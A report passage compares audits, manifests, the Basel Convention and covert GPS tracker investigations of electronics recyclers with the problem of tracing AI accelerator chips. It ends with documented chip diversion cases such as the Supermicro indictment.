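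This arrangement reduces visibility considerably. The bank that handed over its computers may learn only that a certified shredder received the boards. The recycler can find out more, because A(5) requires certified vendors to provide the names and locations of all their own vendors on request, but the recycler doesn't have to ask. SERI could in principle combine the registered charts into a map, but a certified vendor that tracks its own materials to the end doesn't have to register, so parts of the map may be missing. The map would also show only the routes that boards are supposed to take, without the quantities or dates needed to follow one shipment.

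The recycler in effect relies on a certificate instead of knowing the chain, and nobody upstream has a duty to check whether that certificate is sound. This is still stronger than the flow-down clauses in chip sales, because an outside auditor visits every certified company and each company must name the next ones in the chain if asked. Under a rule like A(5), the distributor in the earlier example of four chip sales could have demanded the names of the Nagoya reseller and the Tokyo operator.

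R2v3 is stricter with brokers, which arrange a sale and have the supplier ship directly to the buyer. A broker never handles the goods, so an auditor has no site at which to count them, and Appendix F requires the broker to verify the entire chain using the tests in Appendix A. Many chip resellers operate much like these brokers. SERI found in its 2024 reviews that broker audits needed attention, and it began training auditors to conduct them.

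### What e-Stewards adds

The Basel Action Network launched e-Stewards in 2009 to get recyclers to follow the Basel Convention, including those in countries that had not joined it. The network's *e-Stewards Standard for Ethical and Responsible Reuse, Recycling, and Disposition* (2022) classifies all equipment that a recycler takes in as hazardous waste until the recycler determines otherwise.

Before exporting a device for direct reuse, the recycler must test it and show that it is "fully functional". This means the device performs its key functions, is safe to handle and has no broken parts containing hazardous materials, apart from a narrow exception for some batteries. Scratches and missing software don't matter. The definition comes from technical guidelines under the Basel Convention, according to e-Stewards (2020). Equipment that still needs repair remains waste, so the controls on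 exporting waste apply to it.

A device that passes its test is still waste if the recycler has not confirmed that there is a market for it. This rule addresses an old trick of labeling a container of unsaleable monitors "for reuse" and sending it to a country where somebody will strip them for metal. The recycler must also record identifying information for each item prepared for reuse, and shipments abroad carry a signed declaration that the devices are fully functional.

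The chain of responsibility is longer than under R2v3. *Special Requirements for SIN 562112*, from the US government's purchasing agency (GSA), describes it as accountability for toxic materials through the entire downstream chain. The certificate also covers all of a company's recycling operations in a country, while R2 certifies individual sites. A company therefore can't certify a clean plant and route its shipments through a careless one.

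As well as checking paperwork, the Basel Action Network makes unannounced inspections and hides GPS trackers in equipment. These methods can reveal a false statement even when every document supports it.

### Who supervises the auditors and who pays them

SERI owns the R2 standard and writes the rules for auditing it, but independent companies called certification bodies decide who passes. Accreditation bodies assess whether those companies are competent and impartial. SERI's *Getting Certified* lists three accreditation bodies that take part: ANAB in the United States, JASANZ in Australia and New Zealand, and NABCB in India. According to JASANZ's *Accreditation supporting circular economy*, they apply ISO/IEC 17021-1, an international standard for companies that certify management systems, which the R2 scheme incorporates and adds to.

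SERI supervises the certification bodies too. It reviews samples of their audit reports, sends its own assessors along on planned audits, and inspects some sites without notice. If SERI finds a problem, it notifies the certification body, because only the certification body can suspend or withdraw a recycler's certificate. SERI separated these roles to avoid conflicts of interest.

The recycler pays for nearly all of this, including the audits and a licence from SERI to use the R2 mark. It also chooses its certification body and can move to a competitor if it is dissatisfied. SERI sets minimum requirements for audits, including how long they take, so a certification body can't legitimately win business by cutting audit time below the minimum. Certification bodies can still compete on price, and an auditor known for finding fault is at a commercial disadvantage.

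e-Stewards has the same layers and the same basic flow of money. The difference lies in the owner, which is a campaigning group with a record of exposing bad recyclers. It administers a policy for suspending those that commit serious violations, and it can check their conduct directly with its trackers.

Neither scheme promises a particular rate of detection. Before recyclers can download the standard, SERI makes them accept that "every audit affords only a sampling" and that certification does not demonstrate compliance with the law. SERI does not give the sample size or the chance that an audit would uncover a false entry. An R2 certificate does not meet the definition of "verifiable" used for chips, which requires both a probability and a deadline.

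### The hazardous waste manifest

US law tracks legally hazardous waste more directly. The company that produced the waste (the generator) fills in a numbered form called a *manifest*, which lists the waste, its quantity, the transporters and the facility meant to receive it. Each transporter signs when it takes the load. The receiving facility signs for what arrived and submits the completed form to an electronic system run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so the signed copy gets back to the generator.

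If the signed copy does not arrive, the generator must contact the transporter and the facility. If they cannot resolve the matter by the deadline, which is at most about two months after the pickup, the generator must send the authorities an *exception report*. Most chip sales lack a process like this, in which a missing confirmation triggers an inquiry.

The receiving facility must also report significant differences between the form and the load. For bulk waste, such as a tanker of liquid, a difference is significant if it exceeds 10 percent by weight. For waste in separate containers, any difference in the count is significant, even one drum in a truckload. The rules are much stricter for waste that can be counted, although they don't require each drum to be individually identified.

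A manifest covers one journey. If the receiving facility sends the waste on, it becomes the generator for the next journey and starts a new manifest. The generator and the receiving facility could also agree to sign for waste that never arrived, and the system would record a complete delivery.

The larger limitation is that many loads of electronics don't need a manifest. US rules exempt whole circuit boards sent for recycling because they count as scrap metal. Shredded boards don't legally count as waste if the recycler keeps them in containers and has removed mercury switches and certain batteries. These exemptions encourage recycling, but they leave much of the tracing to voluntary standards and private contracts.

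### The Basel Convention

The Basel Convention of 1989 governs shipments of waste between countries. Before a shipment of controlled waste leaves, the exporting country must notify the importing country and any country the waste will pass through. The importing country then consents, sets conditions or refuses. It must also confirm that the exporter has a contract requiring the company that will treat the waste to do so in an environmentally sound way. One consent can cover repeated shipments for up to a year.

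A *movement document* then travels with each load, and everyone who takes charge of the load signs it. The company that treats the waste must notify the exporter and the exporting country's authorities when it receives the waste and again when it finishes treating it. The second notice confirms treatment, whereas the US manifest shows only that the waste reached a facility. If the company cannot complete the treatment as agreed and nobody finds an alternative, the exporting country must ensure that the exporter takes the waste back.

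For most of the treaty's history, these rules covered electronic waste only if it was hazardous, so an exporter could avoid them by arguing that its load was harmless. The parties closed this gap with amendments, adopted in 2022 and in force since January 2025, that extend prior consent to nonhazardous electronic waste. Baker Institute (2023) recorded opposition to the amendments, along with alternative proposals under a separate agreement among members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its members did not agree on a common treatment of the new categories, so the procedure for trade between them now depends on the countries involved.

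The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, so it is not a party. Parties generally may not trade controlled waste with a non-party unless they have a separate agreement with comparable protections, such as the OECD's. A shipment of circuit boards can therefore leave California legally but be illegal when it arrives in Malaysia, where customs officers are responsible for stopping it.

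Under the Basel Convention, the country most exposed to the harm is notified of a shipment in advance and can refuse it. With chip controls, the exporting government forbids the shipment, and the importing government may not object to it or may actively want the chips. A chip exporter therefore can't expect the same vigilance from port officials in Shenzhen.

### A pallet of circuit boards

Suppose an R2v3-certified recycler in Ohio dismantles old servers and fills a pallet with 600 kilograms of circuit boards. It sells them to a shredding company in Tennessee, which sells the shredded material to a copper smelter in Georgia.

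If the shredder has an R2v3 certificate that covers this work, the Ohio recycler checks the certificate, registers a flowchart that ends in Tennessee, ships the pallet and files the receipt for 600 kilograms. The recycler does not need to know about the smelter. The shredder lists the smelter on its own flowchart, which its own auditor inspects.

If the shredder is uncertified, the Ohio recycler has to check both companies under A(8) and obtain records of the transfer from Tennessee to Georgia. It still cannot follow its own boards, because the shredder mixes them with pallets from 19 other recyclers. The combined lot weighs 12,000 kilograms, and the shredder ships 11,760 kilograms to the smelter. The missing 2 percent is supposedly dust, screws and other waste. The most anyone can show is that the Ohio recycler's pallet went into a lot that weighed about the right amount when it left the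 shredder.

This kind of accounting is known as *mass balance*. For plastics, Recycled Material Standard's *RMS Guidance on USPP Certification Principles* (2024) describes a system in which outputs must equal inputs minus losses, although nobody may know what a given batch physically contains. It also describes a looser method, book and claim, in which a recycler sells the credit for recycling separately from any material. Both methods make sense if the goal is to recover a certain total of plastic or copper, since one kilogram is as good as another.

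Theft can also go undetected under mass balance. Suppose the shredding company lost only 40 kilograms in processing and sold the best 200 kilograms of boards to a dealer overseas. The Ohio recycler would still have a correct receipt for 600 kilograms, and the smelter would have one for 11,760. An auditor would notice the theft only by knowing that this type of shredder normally loses a third of a percent, not 2 percent, or by finding the dealer's payment in the company's accounts. A manifest would not have helped even if the load had needed one, because 240 kilograms is well under 10 percent of 12,000.

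### A retired AI accelerator

Suppose a cloud company in Virginia replaces its H100s with newer chips and gives a server with eight of the H100s to the same Ohio recycler. At first R2v3 controls the server like any other untested machine. The recycler must consider reuse before recycling, so it wipes or destroys the drives and tests the server. The server works, so the recycler can sell it to anyone who may lawfully buy it.

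R2's tracking requirements in Appendix A do not cover companies that receive only tested, wiped and working products, because, as SERI puts it, "functioning products are not subject to downstream control". R2 therefore requires the recycler to find out almost nothing about the buyer of a working server. Appendix A does not require the recycler to check who owns the buyer, where the buyer will install the server or whether the buyer will resell it.

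Export law still applies, and R2v3 requires proof that the recycler's own exports are lawful, so an auditor who found an unlicensed shipment to Shenzhen in the recycler's books should object. But if the recycler sells a server to a dealer in Texas and the dealer ships it to Shenzhen, the recycler's records show only a domestic sale. An investigator could still get the dealer's name from those records.

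A bare H100 module, without its server, might leave R2v3's controls with less testing. It works only on a special board with a heavy power supply, which few recyclers have. Appendix D allows certified sites to replace full tests with other checks for specialty equipment that they can't feasibly test, such as medical devices and telecoms equipment, and accelerator modules might qualify. R2v3 controls broken modules until they reach a smelter, but it releases reusable ones, which are the ones worth smuggling.

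This is reasonable for a standard meant to protect people from toxic waste, since a working server pollutes less in use than when it is burned. e-Stewards would add a record of the individual item and a check that a market for it exists. Used H100s would easily pass the market check because demand for them is strong. The e-Stewards definition of final disposition also includes equipment prepared for direct reuse, so the tracking would end at about the same point.

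*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with licences that identify the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt from licensing if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. Chips that their owners declare inoperable or obsolete would undergo "verified decommissioning", as chemical or nuclear materials do, so that nobody could secretly resell them.

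Recycling rules are designed to catch exporters that claim broken devices still work, so the rules stop applying to a device once someone has shown that it works. Verified decommissioning, by contrast, is designed to catch owners that claim their working chips are junk. Under the proposal, the cloud company in Virginia could lawfully take eight H100s off its books either by reporting who bought them or by proving that they are no longer usable.

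Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain what would count as proof that a chip has been decommissioned. Someone other than the owner would probably have to at least check the serial numbers against a register, watch the chips being destroyed and remove them from the register. Hendrycks and colleagues list the verification of decommissioning among the "wicked" problems, which technical fixes alone cannot settle. One difficulty is that a chip an American cloud company considers too obsolete to power may be highly desirable in a country that can't buy newer ones. A rule that made destroying chips easier than selling them and reporting the sale would also waste usable machines, which R2's preference for reuse is meant to prevent.

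Recyclers already track some individual devices for data security. Appendix B of R2v3 requires records for specific devices when a site wipes them under its stricter procedures, because customers such as banks want to know what happened to every hard drive. There is less reason to keep such records for accelerators, since their main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Extending the records to accelerators would be a modest change for a recycler, but the cloud company would still be paying the firm that certifies the destruction.

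### Weight and serial numbers

The recycling schemes mostly measure material by weight, which is too coarse for tracking chips. An H100 on a plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram, so the 240 kilograms that the Tennessee shredder wrote off as losses would be the weight of about 200 cards. Together, those cards would provide roughly a quarter of the computing power that a data center can rent to Chinese companies before it needs a US license.

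If 200 chips are missing, serial numbers identify which ones, and anyone who later finds one can establish which owner lost it. Serial numbers also expose substitution. A data center could replace 200 H100s with older cards and keep the total weight and count unchanged, but the serial numbers would no longer match the register. Someone has to read the numbers from the chips themselves, because an owner can copy a list or move a label.

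Chips also have to be traced for longer than circuit boards. The circuit boards from Ohio may reach the smelter within a few months, and nobody can divert them after that, so one signed receipt from the smelter is enough if it is honest. A receipt from a data center proves only that the chips were there on the day someone signed it. If a chip remains useful for six years and an outsider has to be able to detect its loss within six months, as Grunewald proposes, the chip needs at least 12 confirmations, and these must continue even if it is sold to a new owner.

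## What audits and hidden trackers found among certified recyclers

An auditor has visited each recycler with an R2 or e-Stewards certificate and found its records acceptable. Few people have tried to check whether the recyclers' old monitors went where the records say. EPA watched auditors at work. The Basel Action Network, which owns e-Stewards, hid trackers in broken equipment and later counted containers in shipping data. Total Reclaim of Seattle, one of the companies the trackers exposed, had exported monitors containing mercury for seven years without its auditors noticing.

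### Nine audits with the EPA watching

For EPA's *Implementation Study of the Electronics Recycling Standards* (2016), the agency and its contractors held 39 interviews and observed nine audits between August 2013 and April 2015. Four were R2 audits, four were e-Stewards audits and one covered both standards. The observers rated the auditor's work, not the recycler's, on a checklist of 144 items in 20 topics, with scores from 1 (ineffective, or not addressed) to 5 (highly effective).

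EPA concluded that the system was working well overall. The people it interviewed, most of whom worked within the system, thought certification had brought order and better management to the industry. The auditors were at their best when checking the recycler's own paperwork and at their worst when checking exports:

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Management system in place | 5.00 |
| Follow-up of the recycler's own failures | 4.83 |
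| Tracking of materials | 4.12 |
| Downstream vendors | 3.85 |
| Compliance with the law | 3.38 |
| Export restrictions | 3.00 |

Distance from the site does not fully explain this, since auditors also scored only 3.87 on health and safety. In their notes on downstream checks, the observers reported that in about half of the audits, the auditor did not thoroughly verify the recycler's procedures for controlling its vendors. Some auditors accepted the existence of a report on a vendor as proof that the vendor conformed, without reviewing the report's contents. One looked at no shipping records and wrote down what the staff said. Some let the recycler choose which records to show them. When an audit covered exports, most auditors did not examine them thoroughly and tended to stop at the first vendor.

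Some auditors did better by picking a hazardous material and following it to final disposition, comparing volumes along the way. This takes time, and people complained of having too little time in 56 percent of the interviews. Several auditors told the observers that they had been unable to finish a mass balance. EPA warned that a recycler could misstate any category the auditor didn't sample, for instance to hide a stockpile of tube glass. It suggested that auditors also question the accounting department, which is sensible because companies keep invoices to get paid rather than to satisfy auditors.

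Of the people EPA asked about auditors' independence, 63 percent saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, because certification bodies want to keep the recyclers as clients. Some participants thought auditors were stricter when ANAB, the American accreditation body, sent someone to watch them. If so, they were probably also stricter when EPA was watching.

The way sites were chosen would also have made the certification system look better. The certification bodies asked their clients in advance, and EPA's *Frequent Questions about the Implementation Study of R2 and e-Stewards Certification Programs* confirms that all nine facilities agreed to the visit. EPA surmised that they expected to pass. More than 550 American facilities held certificates at the end of 2015, and any that were secretly exporting had good reason to decline.

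These biases all favor a good result, so the bad results are much stronger evidence than the favorable verdict. An auditor who skips the shipping records in front of a government observer is unlikely to be more careful alone. Nine announced visits cannot show how often certified recyclers break the rules, and nobody followed a pallet to see where it went. The audits also applied the 2008 and 2013 versions of the standards, before R2v3 changed the downstream rules.

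### Trackers in broken monitors and printers

Between July 2014 and February 2016, the Basel Action Network planted GPS trackers in 205 devices: 76 tube monitors or televisions, 72 flat screens with mercury lamps, and 57 printers. *Scam Recycling* (Hopson and Puckett, 2016) explains that the team first damaged each device beyond economic repair, so that nobody could plausibly claim to be exporting it for reuse. They filmed the installation of each tracker and covertly filmed the delivery.

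A tracker typically turned on once a day, worked out its position from satellite signals and sent it over the mobile phone network. If it had no satellite signal, it sent the location of a phone mast, which might be a mile away, so the data could identify a country or a district but not a building. The team attached the main battery pack to the device separately, so anyone who pulled out the tracker would probably have disconnected the battery pack and caused a sudden drop in charge. Hopson and Puckett saw no such drop and concluded that the exported trackers had left the country inside their monitors and printers.

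Of the 205 devices, 69 (34 percent) went abroad, including 37 to Hong Kong and 11 to mainland China. Of the 152 devices that the team delivered straight to recyclers, 61 (40 percent) were exported, compared with 8 of the 53 (15 percent) that it gave to charity shops and retailers. Hopson and Puckett considered 66 of the exports likely to be illegal, mostly because the importing countries had banned such waste.

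The devices passed through 168 recyclers that the team could identify. Of these, 75 were part of what it called a "chain of export", meaning every company that handled a device on its way abroad. Hopson and Puckett acknowledge that some of the 75 may have been honest firms deceived by a vendor. They could name only 27 companies as the last American holder of an exported device, and these are the more likely culprits.

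In August 2015 a volunteer left a printer containing a hidden tracker with Earthworm Recycling, a small firm in Massachusetts. Within days it was in Vermont, at Good Point Recycling, which had an R2 certificate. It then went to the Chicago area, through Long Beach to Hong Kong, and into a muddy yard where workers were breaking up a pile of printers about 150 feet long. Good Point's owner, a well-known critic of the Basel Action Network, first said he had sent the printer to another R2-certified company, which reportedly exported it to a reputable processor in Hong Kong. The tracker never went near that processor. The owner later said that the printer might have gone through any of three recyclers near Chicago and that he was reviewing this with the partner involved. So at least one certified recycler had trusted its partners with the printer but could not say for certain which of them had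 received it.

Hopson and Puckett compared export rates by the certificate that each company held at the time:

| | R2 | e-Stewards | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices delivered | 48 | 10 | 95 |
| Of these, exported | 23 (48%) | 3 (30%) | 35 (37%) |
| All companies that handled a device | 58 | 13 | 100 |
| Of these, in a chain of export | 31 (53%) | 4 (31%) | 40 (40%) |
| Last American holder before export | 9 | 1 | 17 |

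A few companies held both certificates, so they appear in both columns. Surprisingly, R2 firms did worse than firms with no certificate. Hopson and Puckett suggest that R2's looser export rules attract exporters, or that uncertified firms are smaller and sell through shorter chains, so fewer companies have the chance to export. They also say the difference may be due to chance because the numbers are small.

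The gap in export rates between R2 and uncertified deliveries may well be due to chance. Even if the team had chosen its recyclers at random, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in five. The e-Stewards figure is even less certain. Three exports out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent, and one more export would have raised the e-Stewards rate to 40 percent, above that of the uncertified firms.

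### Lepawsky's objections

In Discard Studies' *Precision is not accuracy*, Josh Lepawsky, a geographer who studies electronic waste, mainly criticizes the team for not choosing its recyclers at random. He does not dispute the individual tracks, but argues that a poorly chosen set of monitors can give the wrong picture of the country even when each one is located very precisely. The team found its sites through state recycling lists and Google searches and described no systematic way of selecting among them. It also didn't adjust for differences between state laws, types of equipment or kinds of recycler.

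Hopson and Puckett had made some of these points themselves. They warned against sweeping conclusions and listed ways in which their regions, devices and charities might be unrepresentative. But they claimed that their deliveries matched the national ratio of about five R2 sites to each e-Stewards site. This shows that neither scheme received more than its share of trackers, but not that the firms chosen were typical of their scheme. Puckett (2016), in *In My Opinion*, replied to a different critic, Steven Elmore, that faulting the study for its limited size was like blaming astronauts who reached the Moon for not going on to Mars. He argued that earlier studies had relied on surveys of companies or on trade statistics for goods that were not waste. This is a fair defense of doing the study, but it does not show that the results support a national rate.

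Lepawsky's objection to comparing the two schemes is stronger. At the time, R2 let companies export equipment for repair before it was fully working if they documented that the shipment was legal, while e-Stewards did not. R2 also had far more certified facilities abroad, including 18 in Hong Kong, where e-Stewards had none. An R2 company would therefore probably export more equipment than an e-Stewards company even if both followed their rules. Puckett answers that R2's rules are the problem because they permit trade that the Basel Convention forbids. He may be right about the rules, but if they differ between the schemes, the export rates can't show which scheme's members cheat more.

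The repair exemption is a poor explanation for the tracked devices, because the team had deliberately ruined them and many ended up in junkyards. Lepawsky anticipates this reply and answers that outsiders cannot check it. The published coordinates were incomplete, and the online map that the MIT Senseable City Lab built for the project did not give a tracker number for every point. The lab's *Tracking E-Waste Across the World* explains that the project had temporarily blurred many locations while investigations were under way. Hopson and Puckett promised full precision on publication, but Lepawsky found that they had only partly delivered it. Their device totals also differ slightly between their list of destinations, which includes 12 exported tube monitors and 20 printers, and their text, which gives 14 and 17.

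Finally, the Basel Action Network had a stake in the result. Its e-Stewards scheme competes with R2, and it used the findings to urge customers to hire only e-Stewards recyclers. Lepawsky would have preferred a properly designed sample, with only anonymous totals published and each scheme privately given its own members' tracks. Hopson and Puckett write that they did offer SERI the names and tracks of its R2 recyclers well before publication, and that SERI declined because it did not need the information. If that is accurate, SERI turned down evidence about its own certificate holders that its auditors could not have produced.

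The network's two roles affected how companies could defend themselves. As the owner of e-Stewards, it investigated the four e-Stewards firms in its data, and three of those cases were still open at publication. In one case, a tube monitor delivered to a firm in New England ended up in China. The firm said it had sent all its tube equipment to another e-Stewards recycler. That recycler produced a detailed record of processing the glass from the shipment in-house, but a record of a whole lot of glass cannot show what happened to one particular monitor. Hopson and Puckett reported that these documents supported the firm's claim, but did not explain how the monitor had reached China.

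The tracks show that neither R2 nor e-Stewards certification reliably kept broken equipment out of foreign junkyards, since firms with each certification handled devices that went there. They also show that a recycler's website, contracts and certificate can all be in order while its monitors are in Hong Kong. The study does not support the claim that 40 percent of American electronic waste goes abroad, or the ranking of the two schemes. It also gives no sound basis for calculating national tonnage, and Hopson and Puckett offered their tonnage figure only as an illustration.

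### Naming the right company

The network published more tracking results in September 2017 and named seven organizations, none of them certified to e-Stewards. Staub's *Tracking project accuses more companies of e-scrap exports* reports that the network mistakenly accused Great Lakes Electronics of Warren, Michigan, instead of Great Lakes Recycling of Oak Park, and corrected the error after a reporter called.

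Another of the seven, CompuCycle of Houston, held an R2 certificate and denied exporting the printer. It said it had delivered 15 skids of printers to a partner in Fort Worth on 13 July, after confirming that the partner followed R2, and that the network had not contacted it before publishing. This denial is compatible with the tracker's route, because CompuCycle could have delivered every printer to Fort Worth and somebody there could have sent one to Hong Kong. A tracker is good evidence of where a printer went, but establishing who decided to send it there takes other evidence, such as contracts, payments or a warehouse worker's testimony.

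An earlier case in Georgia used both trackers and a human source. In 2014 a whistleblower pointed the network toward Diversified Recycling, an R2-certified company with a state contract. Hopson and Puckett write that investigators watched its trucks take tube monitors to Sarah's Trading, a small strip-mall shop where workers smashed them by hand. The investigators then used trackers to follow the debris to a landfill licensed only for construction waste. The shop's owner was sentenced to six months in prison for conspiring to dispose of hazardous waste illegally. Export records would not have revealed the scheme, because nothing in it had crossed a border at the time.

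### Ten brokers and 10,000 containers

The 2016 study tracked devices dropped off at public collection points, so it missed traders that buy in bulk from businesses. In October 2025, Basel Action Network's *Following the Smoke* announced an investigation of these traders. The investigation combined bills of lading and other trade data with field visits and some GPS tracking. It identified ten American companies that had together exported more than 10,000 containers of suspected electronic waste between January 2023 and February 2025. Eight of the ten held R2v3 certificates.

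The network called the companies brokers because they typically send material on to firms in developing countries instead of recycling it themselves. It estimated that the whole industry ships about 2,000 containers of used electronics from American ports each month, as Associated Press (2025) reported. On these figures, the ten companies accounted for roughly a fifth of the trade.

Unlike the trackers, this design covers thousands of shipments and does not depend on who received a planted monitor, but the data show only what the shipper declared, not what was in the container. The network alleges that companies mislabel much of the waste as "commodity materials" or "working electronics", according to Eco-Business' *US e-waste exports to Asia may exceed US$1 billion, new report finds*. Semsotai, one of the ten, told the Associated Press that it exports only working components for reuse, never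 scrap, and accused the network of bias. PPM Recycling said it follows all regulations. Six of the companies did not reply.

The network valued the shipments at more than $1 billion, or about $100,000 a container. In 2016, a small flat screen for dismantling sold for around $3.50, so a container of 3,000 would have been worth about $10,500. The ten companies were evidently shipping something more valuable than broken monitors. The value is consistent with Semsotai's account of working components, but also with scrap rich in circuit boards, which R2 controls and importing countries may prohibit. Telling the two apart would require opening the containers or testing the contents.

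Resource Recycling, a trade publication, noted that the network did not accuse the companies of specific crimes, which is reasonable given the evidence. A container of used electronics bound for Malaysia justifies an inspection, but it does not by itself prove a violation of R2v3, because the standard exempts tested, working equipment from its downstream rules. If inspections showed that the containers held untested scrap, the result would be worse for R2v3 than the 2016 findings were for its predecessor, because the newer version requires brokers that never handle the goods to verify their entire chain.

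Two of the ten companies, Attan Recycling and IQA Metals, both of Chino, California, had also appeared in the 2016 and 2017 tracking reports. Neither was certified when it handled its tracked devices in the first study, although IQA Metals obtained R2 certification a few months after its printer went to Hong Kong. On its website at the time, IQA Metals promised strict control of hazardous exports. Attan told Staub in 2017 that it shipped no electronic waste abroad and that all its customers were in the United States, though a US customer could still export the goods.

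Large customers have mostly responded with more auditing. The network's trackers linked Best Buy, the electronics retailer, to some of the exports. Resource Recycling reports that Best Buy already required its recyclers to hold an R2 or e-Stewards certificate and undergo regular audits, including of their downstream vendors. The company has since begun testing additional audits of American facilities. These might help if the auditors choose their own samples and follow payments. If they repeat the problems EPA saw in 2013 to 2015, Best Buy will pay for a second review of the same documents.

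### How Total Reclaim's exports came to light

Total Reclaim would have been an unlikely suspect because it was one of the oldest recyclers in the Pacific Northwest and a founding member of e-Stewards. It had appeared as an expert in the Basel Action Network's 2002 film about electronics dumping, and its representatives publicly supported processing waste responsibly at home. The e-Stewards standard prohibited it from sending broken flat screens containing mercury to developing countries.

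The network had not set out to test Total Reclaim. Its team left two flat screens with small recyclers in Oregon. Both went through a truck depot in Portland to Total Reclaim in Seattle, then to a property the company leased at the port, and then to Hong Kong. Total Reclaim at first told the network that this was impossible and suggested that the trackers must have come loose and gone abroad in a shipment of black plastic.

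The explanation was clever, because recyclers have ordinary reasons to ship plastic and an auditor reading the bill of lading would have had no reason to object. But the battery data counted against it, since a tracker that came loose should have lost its main power supply. Jim Puckett, the network's director, then visited the sites in Hong Kong in March 2016 with a public television crew. They found boxes labeled as coming from a public library in Tacoma and a hospital in Bellingham. Other boxes had Total Reclaim's own labels, including one from an Earth Day collection the company had run.

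Total Reclaim admitted the exports and apologized in May 2016, and the network withdrew the company's certificate for at least two years. Washington State's investigators found that the exports had continued for seven years. According to Paben (2016), in *BAN names companies involved in exporting*, the state fined the company $444,000 for illegally disposing of the screens, and the company contested the fine. Federal prosecutors later charged the company's two owners, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. In 2019 a judge sentenced each to 28 months in prison.

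The fraud charge matters because US law restricts few exports of used electronics, but lying to customers about them can still be a serious crime. Hopson and Puckett had made this argument in a legal memorandum, based on the earlier case of Executive Recycling in Colorado. That company received a $4.5 million fine in 2013 and its owner a 30-month sentence, after they had falsely promised customers that they would recycle responsibly. The written promises in these cases did not stop the exports, but they became evidence of fraud once somebody had shown where the monitors were.

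### What the trackers caught and the auditors missed

For seven years, Total Reclaim's auditors and customers relied on the company's word and records to know where the screens went. The e-Stewards program had added unannounced inspections, which can catch unsafe work or a hidden stockpile on the premises but are much less useful for catching a truck that leaves at night or loads at another address. To find the screens, an inspector would have had to visit the leased property at the port on the right day or already know which boxes to follow.

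The trackers had three advantages over audits. An outsider chose the monitors, so recyclers could not steer the sample toward their best records, as some did in front of EPA. Nobody in the chain knew which monitors to treat carefully. The trackers also kept reporting after each sale, so no company had to name its downstream vendor. Trackers in two monitors left with small Oregon firms exposed a much larger company further down the chain. An auditor following the same route would have needed cooperation from every company, including the larger one, which had something to hide.

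Documents still helped in these cases. Total Reclaim's labels tied the boxes to the company, and a recycler's records can help establish who sold a tracked printer to whom. But the documents were useful because investigators could compare them with independent evidence from the trackers. Without that evidence, an auditor could only compare the company's records with each other, and a company that commits fraud carefully will keep its records consistent.

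However, a tracker that shows no export is weak evidence that the recycler behaved well. The trackers reported for an average of 98 days, and Hopson and Puckett think that crushing or shredding destroyed most of those that stopped early. A tracker that stops reporting in Ohio may be in an American shredder, as the recycler promised, but it may also have a dead battery or be in a shipping container whose walls block the signal. The team's count of exports is therefore a minimum for its 205 devices. The study also placed only about one device with each recycler. A company that exported a third of its monitors would have passed such a test two times out of three.

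After the Total Reclaim case, e-Stewards recyclers agreed to let the Basel Action Network plant trackers at random in their equipment as part of its checks. Recycling Today reported the network's claim that no other electronics recycling certification did this. Hopson and Puckett expected exports to fall once recyclers knew that any monitor might contain a tracker. This is plausible, since the risk would apply to every shipment and not just to the week of the audit, but they had no before-and-after figures to show it. The results would also be more credible if someone else planted the trackers, because the network would be testing its own paying members.

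## How AI chips were diverted in the documented cases

The evidence comes from prosecutors, journalists and researchers who reconstructed events after the chips had moved. Nobody has published a tracker study of AI servers like the one on old monitors. A guilty plea is an admission in court, but an indictment contains only accusations, and a press report may rely on people who haven't been questioned under oath.

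| Case | Check that failed | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Buyer's identity, inspection | One guilty plea (October 2026); the main defendant denies the charges |
| Hao Global | Written promise, shipping papers | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner |
| Relabeled chips in New Jersey | Labels | Two men charged in late 2025 |
| "William", a broker | On-site check | Press report |
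| Megaspeed | Inventory | Press reports and US scrutiny; both companies deny diversion |
| Servers exported through Taiwan | Export documents | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Chinese universities | Controls on resale | Purchase contracts read by researchers |

### The customer behind the order

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian server builder. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but the company confirmed its connection to all three the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

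In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got a Southeast Asian company, referred to as Company-1, to order servers in its own name, and that its executives then helped prepare false records presenting it as the end user. Many of the servers went from American assembly lines to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, where a logistics firm repacked them for shipment to China, for which nobody involved had a licence.

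Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Most headlines use this figure, which covers all the servers purchased, whether or not they were diverted. Prosecutors valued the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the indictment's allegation that most of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the conspirators diverted between half and all of them. It converts the full $2.5 billion into roughly 80,000 chips, about half of them B200s. On that conversion, with eight chips to a server, $510 million would be about 2,000 servers.

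Company-1 was a large enough customer that its orders should have attracted attention. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that it provided 5% of Supermicro's revenue from 2024 to 2025. Prosecutors say it also had too little capacity to store or use what it was buying. BIS has listed orders that exceed a site's capacity as a red flag since May 2025, when the most brazen shipments allegedly took place.

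The check on the buyer's identity was weak because it consisted of documents, and a senior executive of the seller was among those accused of falsifying them. An end-user certificate is meant to protect a seller from a dishonest buyer, but it offers much less protection if one of the seller's own managers knows what the compliance department looks for and helps the buyer write it.

The buyer may also have looked respectable. Bloomberg News, citing unnamed sources, identified Company-1 as OBON Corp of Bangkok, a firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named Alibaba as one of the final customers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba told Reuters that it had no business ties with Supermicro, OBON or the brokers, and that its data centers had never used banned Nvidia chips. Reuters could not immediately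 reach OBON.

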